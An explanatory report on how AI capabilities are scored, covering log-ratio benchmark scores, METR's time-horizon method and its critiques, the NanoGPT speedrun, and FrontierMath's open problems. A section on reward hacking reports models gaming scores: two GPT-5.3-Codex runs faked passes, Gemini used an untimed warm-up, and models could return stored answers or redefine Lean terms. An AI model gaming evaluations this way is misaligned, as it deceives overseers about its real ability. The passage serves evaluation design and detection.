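Suppose J is the quantity that a task measures, such as run time or a contest score. Each task has a baseline, J_base, that scores 0 and a human or expert reference, J_ref, that scores 1. Dong and colleagues derive the rest of the scale from two requirements:

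1. The score should not depend on the unit. Switching from seconds to milliseconds multiplies both J and J_base by 1,000, so the score has to be a function f of their ratio, x = J/J_base.
2. Credit for successive improvements should add up. If one change multiplies J by x and the next multiplies it by y, the total credit should be f(xy) = f(x) + f(y).

The only continuous functions that meet the second requirement are multiples of the logarithm, f(x) = k log x. Choosing k so that the reference scores 1 gives

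score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

Negative results become 0 (the floor), and results above 3 become 3 (the clip). An attempt that fails the task's validity check also scores 0. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

With a baseline of 100 seconds and a reference of 50, each halving of the run time earns one point. A run of 25 seconds scores log(0.25)/log(0.5) = 2, and a run of 12.5 seconds scores 3. The table compares this with linear scores, which divide the time a run saves over the baseline by the 50 seconds the reference saves.

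| Run time | Pass/fail | Linear score from seconds | Linear score from speed | Log-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | Fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 s | Fail | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 50 s | Pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 s | Pass | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 12.5 s | Pass | 1.75 | 7 | 3 |
| 6.25 s | Pass | 1.88 | 15 | 3 (4 before the clip) |

When a program's running time falls from 25 to 12.5 seconds, a linear score based on seconds rises by a quarter of a point, while one based on speed rises by four points. A log-ratio score changes by the same amount whether the evaluator records seconds or speed. Linear scores also let a few tasks dominate the average. Scores in one ALE-Bench contest span four orders of magnitude, and the top 5% of tasks supply 79% of the linear total, compared with 11% of the log-ratio total.

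Percentiles avoid extreme values, but they depend on which other models are in the comparison. On ALE-Bench, adding or removing models reversed the order of up to a third of model pairs.

Clipping scores at 3 keeps a task with a weak reference solution from dominating the average. In SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for speeding up real software, the expert's solution to one task is only 1.001 times as fast as the original code. Without a clip, a model that doubled the speed would score about 693 on that task. The limit of 3 is a convention, and clipping affected 4% of the ALE-Bench runs. Agreement with human contest ratings stayed between 0.90 and 0.94 when Dong and colleagues lowered the limit to 2 or removed it.

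Because of the clip, the recommended score has a maximum, which a model would reach by getting 3 on every task. Dong and colleagues advise replacing the reference when many runs reach the clip. Tasks can also have their own limits, since no program can run in zero time and some contests have a best possible answer.

### Results on four other sets of tasks

Dong and colleagues applied the same comparison to every benchmark they found with published numerical results for individual runs. In AlgoTune, models try to speed up numerical programs, and MLE-bench uses data-science competitions from Kaggle. METR's tasks are the ones it uses to estimate time horizons. The table shows the number of tiers among the top ten models, or among all seven for SWE-fficiency.

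| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass/fail | Credit up to the reference | Credit beyond the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | Not available |

Only ALE-Bench shows a large benefit from scores with no upper limit. On MLE-bench, pass/fail scores based on medals already separated the leaders, and a few extreme Kaggle results made the numerical score noisier. Few runs beat the human reference on METR's tasks, and the published data stop at the reference, so Dong and colleagues couldn't calculate a score beyond it. On SWE-fficiency, partial credit below the reference helped most. The benchmark's official score is also continuous, but it put all seven models in one tier because it uses a harmonic mean, in which failed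 tasks dominate.

Scores with no upper limit solve the problem of every model passing, but when every model fails, they help only if weak attempts still earn some credit. On ALE-Bench, the baseline is a human contestant at the bottom quartile, so a model can score above zero without reaching the median. The log-ratio score therefore gave some credit to all of the 9% of earlier models that failed every task under the median-human bar. Partial credit capped at the reference worked just as well for these models.

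If no model can write a valid program, or none improves on the baseline, every model scores zero again. Evaluators who want to compare weak models therefore need an easy validity check and a low baseline. AlgoTune's baseline is a speed of zero, so a correct program that runs half as fast as the reference solver still earns more than half a point. Partial credit like this isn't possible for tasks where only a complete answer has any value.

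### The numbers that Terminal-Bench throws away

Some pass/fail tests already measure a quantity and then discard it. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the model has to speed up a slow database query. The verifier times the new query, compares the time with a threshold and reports only whether the query passed. Dong and colleagues found such a threshold in 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. They found none in samples of 20 to 30 tasks from each of three other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, so most agent tasks would need a redesign before they could be scored this way.

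They re-ran 13 of the 18 tasks, changing the tests only to print the quantity. Four models attempted each task three times, for a total of 156 runs that cost about $115. Pass rates separated GPT-5.3-Codex from the other three but left Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied.

The tied models differed widely on individual tasks. All their attempts at a portfolio-optimization task passed, but Opus's median speed-up was 10.9-fold, while the other two models' medians were 1.3-fold, about the same as the reference. On a task that required rebuilding a neural network, their median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60. Of all passing runs, 69% beat the reference solution.

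The printed quantities added less to the overall ranking. They separated one more pair of models, Opus and Gemini, but only when the comparison included failed runs as well as passes. With three attempts per task, this result is borderline.

Cost also separates agents with similar pass rates. Among six tied agents near the top of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, median token use varied by a factor of 7.3. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting cost separately from performance, because a score that combined the two on ALE-Bench mostly ranked models by how cheap they were.

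### The NanoGPT speedrun

Speed-ups can also measure skill at AI research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, entrants modify a program that trains a small language model on eight graphics processors, and the program that reaches a fixed level of prediction error fastest wins. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds. Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents could reproduce some of these records, but an agent can also start from a record and try to beat it.

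METR had begun to run out of pass/fail tasks hard enough to find a model's limits. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. By September, METR (2026) was also using the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun competition.

In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its strong speedrun performance and information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development but thought it unlikely. Making a training program faster is some evidence of that ability, but the speedrun sets the goal in advance, and research also involves choosing problems and interpreting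 results.

The speedrun can also compare models that all fall short of people. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 unaided runs by 18 models on a version that concerns the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the parameters of the model being trained. All 18 models would have scored zero if the pass mark had been the human record. Measured by how much of the gap to that record they closed, the best run, by Claude Fable 5, scored 81.7%, and the weakest model's best run scored about 8%.

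These percentages depend on how long the models worked. Opus 5's best run closed 53.6% of the gap in 2.9 days, while Fable 5's lasted 8.7 days. Prime Intellect's figures for the first 24 hours imply that Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap by then and Opus 5 about 36%, so most of the final 28-point difference appeared later. The results also depend on the scaffold. Kimi K3 closed 52.2% of the gap with one scaffold and 45.8% with another.

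Small gains can also not be real. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that keeps the best of many timings will seem to make progress even if its changes do nothing. In one set of long speedrun attempts, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve on the starting program, but repeated timing of their final versions showed no gain. This error matters most for weak models, whose real improvements are smallest.

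### Head-to-head ratings

Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess, need neither a pass mark nor a reference solution. Two models compete, and the evaluator records who wins. If their ratings are R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has a 76% chance of winning, and a player rated 400 points above has a 91% chance. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more when the result is more surprising. The Elo formula for these chances is the Rasch curve with an opponent in place of a task. One logit equals about 174 Elo points.

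Head-to-head comparison can show which of two models is better even when both would fail an absolute test. Two chess programs may both lose every game to a grandmaster, yet one may beat the other nine times out of ten. If the task isn't a game, the comparison needs a judge or a numerical measure to determine which attempt is better, and any bias in that method will also bias the ratings.

The ratings are only relative, so the highest-rated model in a group may still be unable to complete the task. Ratings of 1,000 and 1,200 predict the same result as ratings of 2,000 and 2,200. Evaluators can link ratings from different years by keeping some opponents unchanged, such as old models or people with established ratings. To use the ratings for early warning, they would also have to find out what a model at a given rating can do.

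Although Elo has no maximum, head-to-head tests can saturate. If one model wins every game, the results put no upper limit on its lead. If both play almost perfectly, most games are draws. The strongest chess engines would draw endlessly from the normal starting position, so their tournaments begin from unbalanced positions (Lewis, 2026, *General capability*).

### Scores and the missing unit of capability

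Lewis objects more generally that capability has no natural unit. Benchmark scores can usually rank models, but equal differences in score need not represent equal differences in ability. A model that beats another 99.9% of the time has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but that doesn't make it 1,000 times better at programming. Estimates from item response theory have the same problem, because the distances between models depend on the curve the statistician assumes.

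Research ability has no natural unit, unlike run time. In the worked example, the second halving of run time earns the same credit as the first, but it could be much harder because the model may already have used the obvious improvements, or it could follow easily from the same idea. The log-ratio also counts the distance from baseline to reference as one point on every task, although one expert may have doubled a program's speed and another improved it by 10%. A score of 2 therefore shows that a model went beyond the reference, but not that it is twice as capable as the expert.

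Evaluators can convert a difference in scores into human working time, which is easier to relate to the pace of research than points on a benchmark. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a training script run faster, with help from a randomly assigned model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The result comes from a pilot with one task.

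### Reward hacking when the score is a number

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended work. One hacked task adds only one pass to a pass/fail benchmark, but it can outweigh all the other tasks when scores have no upper limit. Suppose the reference solution to each of 40 tasks is twice as fast as the baseline, and a model matches the reference on 39 of them. On the last task, the model returns a stored answer and appears to be 1,000 times as fast as the baseline. Its average score is about 26 with the linear speed score, 1.22 with an unclipped log-ratio and 1.05 with the clip.

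The clip limits the damage from cheating but doesn't detect it. The extra detail in a numerical score can help detect it. In the Terminal-Bench re-run, two passing GPT-5.3-Codex runs were reward hacks, and both stood out in the printed quantities. A real breakthrough would stand out too, so someone has to inspect extreme results before accepting or rejecting them.

Dong and colleagues propose a separate validity check that is hard to tamper with, so that an invalid attempt gets no credit however fast it runs. The check has to cover whatever a model might sacrifice for speed. If it tests accuracy on only a few inputs, a program can be fast on those and wrong elsewhere. Measuring the final program on a clean machine with new inputs would also catch cheats like Gemini's use of an untimed warm-up.

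A model can also do well on a public contest by recalling past winning solutions. The NanoGPT speedrun publishes the code for every record, so a model that starts from an old record may reproduce a later one from its training data. Starting from the newest record reduces this risk, but other AI agents may have already improved that record, leaving fewer easy gains for the model under test. Evaluators therefore have to choose a starting point for each model that is recent enough to rule out copying but still leaves room for improvement.

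## METR's time horizon: difficulty measured in human working time

Most tasks have no run time or contest score to improve, but every task takes people some time to do. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures difficulty by that time. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software and machine learning. The shortest take people a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Writing a script to convert data between two formats takes 56 minutes, and the longest tasks take up to 30 hours. The calculation has three steps:

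1. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. More than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. For 21 tasks without such times, researchers estimated the length.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times. If the task gives a numerical score, a pass means reaching roughly the human level.
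3. A statistical program finds the curve that best fits the model's passes and failures.

The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of passing, t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It is the Rasch curve with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and an adjustable slope. When t equals h, the chance of passing is one half.

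Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The curve that fits these results has h = 4 hours and β = 1.

| Task length | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |
| 64 hours | 6% |

This model's 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

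In principle, the scale has no upper limit. When models pass nearly everything in the collection, evaluators can add tasks of 50 or 500 hours without changing the difficulty values of the old ones. The scale can also compare models that fail the longest tasks. With the same slope, a model with a one-hour horizon would pass about 2% of 64-hour tasks, compared with 6% for the model in the table. Both would usually fail these tasks, but easier tasks can tell the models apart, as in adaptive tests. An adaptive test has to guess the difficulty of tasks that every model fails, whereas METR's scale bases it on how long people take to do them.

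A task does not count as long just because it combines many short ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. Debugging a complex system is a better example of a long task, since each repair may reveal a problem that only someone familiar with the earlier work can understand.

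### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, so its chance of passing any one task of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passes about a third, always fails about a third, and gets mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends more on which tasks a model can do than on luck within a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that repeated runs of the same task in METR's data can show how an agent's risk of failure changes as it works, which the curve can't.

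The human times are for people new to the project. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would. A two-hour task is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee.

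The 50% success level is also a convention. Lewis argues that for work such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative. The same could apply to a dangerous capability if an attacker can keep trying after many failures.

In the first results, horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues trusted this rate more than any single horizon. If the collection contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon is too long, but the growth rate changes much less.

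### Running out of long tasks

For its second version, Time Horizon 1.1, METR expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so METR estimated how long the others take. The added tasks reduced the uncertainty in strong models' time horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the best estimate.

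They also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, partly because the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The models had not changed, but METR had also moved to new evaluation software, which had a smaller effect.

Claude Opus 4.6 soon used up most of the extra room. METR's best estimate of its horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much such an estimate depends on a few tasks and on the shape of the curve:

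- Without the tasks that METR has made public, the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A better performance produced a shorter horizon because the original curve had to be shallow to account for a few failures on easy tasks, and a shallow curve crosses 50% further out.
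- Other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. Even passing all five would provide little evidence about longer tasks. With one attempt at each, five passes rule out only pass rates below about 55%, which is barely enough to place the horizon beyond those tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

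A different collection of tasks can give a very different horizon for the same model. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the method to another benchmark and got 37.7 hours for Opus 4.6, about three times METR's estimate. Its doubling time, 4.8 months, was much closer to METR's recent figures. It is therefore safer to compare horizons within one collection than to treat a 12-hour horizon as a property of the model.

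### The November 2026 update

METR extended the scale on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

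That is faster than the earlier trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee calculated that growth at the 2019–2025 rate would have put the best horizon somewhat below 20 hours by the end of 2026.

The longer tasks make a figure above 16 hours more credible than it would have been in May, but they bring back the problem of uncertain task lengths. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as estimated to take people far longer than those in the original collection. In its March analysis, METR found that 80% of its estimated task lengths were within a factor of four of the true length. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel out, but a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate would still skew the result. If METR's estimates for the long tasks were all twice the true length,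 a measured horizon of 27 hours would correspond to a true one of about 13 or 14 hours.

### Tasks that need judgement

The update also includes work that no program can grade. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and did not consider any of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These tasks matter because developers can train models most easily where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Progress there may not carry over to choosing a research direction, where success is harder to define and slower to confirm. METR had seen signs of this earlier, when agents performed substantially worse if their work was scored as a whole and not just by automatic tests. Kwa and colleagues had also rated tasks on 16 features that make work "messy", such as a changing environment.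 Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, though they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks.

None of the designs counted as useful, so the evaluation-design task can separate models only if METR's researchers give partial credit. The argument-scoring task can give information earlier because a model's scores can be closer to or further from a human standard, though that standard is uncertain when good judges disagree about an argument. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, so these tasks show some progress below the human level.

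METR had begun using such tasks before the update. In September, it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report, and on Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a test of conceptual reasoning. These tests only supplemented METR's main evidence, which included Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

Other evaluators have found a similar gap between benchmarks and judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of general capability.

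### Is a tenfold increase always the same size?

METR assumes in its curve that a task's difficulty for models rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so going from three minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. It replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from the models' results.

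The fitted curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 30-minute task was therefore not much harder for models than a 2-minute one, and a model whose horizon rose from 4 to 15 minutes had improved less than it appears to on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on held-out task families better than the straight line did on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincided, so this criticism affects the earlier part of the trend more than the latest figures. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

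They also calculated each model's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of ability on this collection of tasks even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

This result bears on the idea that longer tasks can extend the scale indefinitely. The curve could be flat or steep beyond 30 hours, and an analysis that assumes a straight line would not reveal which. A model might jump from a 50-hour to a 500-hour horizon with little real improvement if the curve were flat, while horizons could stall even as ability kept rising if it were steep. Evaluators can measure a task's length in human hours by timing people, but they need results from models to determine how much harder longer tasks are for models.

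### Uncertain human times

The method treats each task's length as exact, but METR estimated in its March analysis that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of the true length. The longest recorded lengths are also likely overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One correction for this would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

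ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable:

- Allowing for uncertain human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
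- Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

The last change is large because METR averages only successful times. If one person finishes in six hours and two others give up after ten, the task counts as a six-hour task, although most people would need longer. This bias makes the published horizons shorter, while the exaggeration of the longest lengths makes them longer, so it isn't clear whether they are too long or too short overall.

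ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the doubling time. If METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, the recorded lengths of those tasks would be too short relative to the easy ones, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

### Shorter horizons inside companies

The largest reported discrepancy comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares horizons projected from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For models METR hadn't measured, Naam estimated the horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the projection was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate,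 which works out at about 12 minutes.

Part of this gap comes from the choice of an 80% success threshold. The OpenAI report that Naam uses estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The 50% horizon on that work would therefore be around two or three hours, more than ten times the 80% horizon. In METR's original data, the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

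Naam answers three objections: that the Epoch index may be the wrong basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to pass 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the curve in the worked example, that would cut the measured 80% horizon from one hour to 15 minutes, but the 50% horizon only from four hours to about 2.8.

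METR's cautions also explain part of the gap. It has long said that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced professional's job. If OpenAI's times are for its own staff, and those staff work 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers, a 33-fold gap would shrink to between about twofold and sevenfold.

A constant difference in human speed can't explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. But OpenAI's figures also show that success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Assuming the slope in the worked example, the 50% horizon would have nearly tripled in those seven months. Either estimate could be misleading if staff gave agents harder work as the models improved.

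Internal data shows how much work people can now hand over to models, including badly specified requests. METR's tasks are a better controlled test of what a model can do when the goal is clear, which is closer to what an evaluator needs for early warning.

### The cost of timing people, and other measures of difficulty

Extending the scale to longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. METR's entire first collection took fewer human hours than that. The same plan would take 4,000 hours for tasks that last a working week, and about 16,700 for tasks that last a month.

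Failed attempts make it more expensive to time people. In the first collection, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks longer than about a minute. At that rate, getting two successful times per task would take nearly four attempts. METR already relies on expert estimates for most of its long tasks because they are far cheaper, but they are less accurate.

Item response theory infers difficulty from models' results, so it needs no human timing. The Epoch index uses this approach and can combine many benchmarks, but its scale has no everyday meaning. For tasks that every model fails, difficulty still has to be estimated from something other than the models' results.

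Nguyen and Fithian note that human time poorly predicted models' success at understanding video and at a broad range of workplace tasks, and they suggest that robotics may need a different measure. An evaluator could combine human time with messiness or the type of work, both of which affect success among tasks of similar length, but would need to check each added feature separately against models' results.

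Another option is to measure the combined cost of human and AI work. Suppose a task takes an unaided expert 40 hours at $100 an hour, or $4,000. No model can do it alone, but the expert needs only 10 hours with model A and 25 with model B. If each model's use costs $200, the totals are $1,200 and $2,700. Both models have a pass rate of zero, but comparing the costs shows that model A contributes more. Timing people also costs less when they work with a model, because they finish sooner.

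METR's pilot comparing people working with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 shows how to collect such data, though it counted only active human time. A combined cost changes whenever models or prices do, so evaluators who want a stable measure of difficulty would have to keep the assisting model and the prices fixed. A model can also score well in this comparison by saving people a lot of time, even if it can't plan and finish the work alone. Dangerous-capability tests often need to measure both abilities.

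## Open mathematical problems as a benchmark

METR can time people on a task only if someone can finish it. An open mathematical problem has no human completion time or reference solution because nobody has solved it yet. Evaluators have started using such problems anyway, because models have mastered one of the hardest mathematics tests with known answers.

### FrontierMath Tier 4: from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months

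Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of mostly private problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported a best score of 6.3% that month, with most leading models at zero. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 scored problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both.

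In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Tier 4 also depended on secrecy. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20. An open problem has no answer key to leak until someone solves it.

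### Answers that a program can check

Epoch's first replacement, FrontierMath: Open Problems, began early in 2026 with 14 problems and grew to 50 in July. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and three editors, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, review how much a solution would matter. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, even for the lowest of the four grades, a problem must be at least ten years old and two independent teams must have worked on it. Epoch gives each model four attempts per problem, each with a million tokens of output.

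Every problem needs an answer that is hard to find but easy to check. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two of the 668 rows agree in exactly half their places. To check a proposed grid, a computer only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows. Other problems require a method that works in every case, so the model submits an algorithm and the verifier runs it on cases that nobody has solved. Passing is strong evidence that the method works in general, but it isn't a proof.

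People still have to decide whether to credit a solution to humans or AI. In August, a team working with AI solved a problem about the symmetries of polynomials, graded a "major advance" in the pilot. One author thought the human reasoning was practically impossible to separate from the AI's, so Epoch counted the solution as human. That month, it also provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which three people had found with Claude. In September, Epoch added a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work alone, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*.

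Epoch has also removed faulty or unsuitable problems. Two had verifiers that might have missed correct solutions, and a third may have no counterexample small enough to check. Epoch dropped two more because solving them would not have been important enough, and the page for one of them records an AI-generated solution. If evaluators discard problems that look easy in hindsight, AI will seem weaker than it is on the ones that remain.

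### The 68 conjectures of FrontierMath Erdős

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) accepts proofs, so it can include many problems that don't ask for a checkable object. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Bloom's website listed 652 as open in August 2026. Many of his problems are obscure, and some that AI solved needed only small changes to well-known techniques. The benchmark therefore uses 68 conjectures that Bloom chose as the most interesting and apparently difficult. Each had to be one whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

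Each conjecture is a statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The model has to prove the statement or its negation. A separate program confirms that the submission proves exactly the original statement, uses only Lean's standard axioms and passes a fresh check outside the model's environment. This stops a model from cheating, such as by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial. The program can't check whether the Lean statement matches the question Erdős asked, so Bloom reviewed the statements that Epoch had translated with AI.

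Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Announcements of AI proofs often leave out the failures, the cost and the amount of human help, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The fixed limits let Epoch compare models that work alone on the same problems with the same budget.

In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures (3%). The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), every unsuccessful attempt ran out of budget, so the four models that scored zero didn't differ in whether they gave up early either. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but Epoch didn't count it because the attempt went over budget, costing $405. Epoch had been metering the model at an older model's prices, which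 allowed it to overspend.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups. The table covers all its attempts at the five conjectures it solved.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
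| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All ten solutions to problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, so the model's lead on those two was probably not luck. Its failures are harder to interpret. It completed two to five attempts at each of 56 of the other conjectures and solved none of them. Three failures in a row rule out only pass rates above about 63%. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem would fail all three attempts about 30% of the time.

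By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The September scores were four zeros and a 3%, which gave little indication that a quarter of the problems would be solved within two months. OpenAI used an internal model, so the increase could be due to a stronger model, more computation or both.

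### A zero without a reference solution

The Terminal-Bench 3 audit could run a reference solution to show that a task no model had solved could be solved. An open problem has no reference solution, so a score of zero may mean that the model is too weak, that no solution of the required kind exists, or that finding one takes more than the budget allows.

Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of its Open Problems can't be solved as stated. A verifier can confirm that an object has the right properties, but it can't show that none exists. FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids this problem by accepting disproofs, which account for two of GPT-6 Astra's five results. A conjecture could still be independent of Lean's axioms, meaning that neither it nor its negation can be proved from them.

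A model may also find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model's proof settling Erdős's unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Most of that length came from a deep result that Lean's library lacked. The zero scores therefore partly measure skill at formalization.

Failing a whole set of open problems is better evidence of a model's limits than failing one, which may be unsolvable. If each of ten problems has an independent 40% chance of being unsolvable, the chance that all ten are is about 1 in 10,000. A model that fails all ten has therefore almost certainly failed at least one solvable problem.

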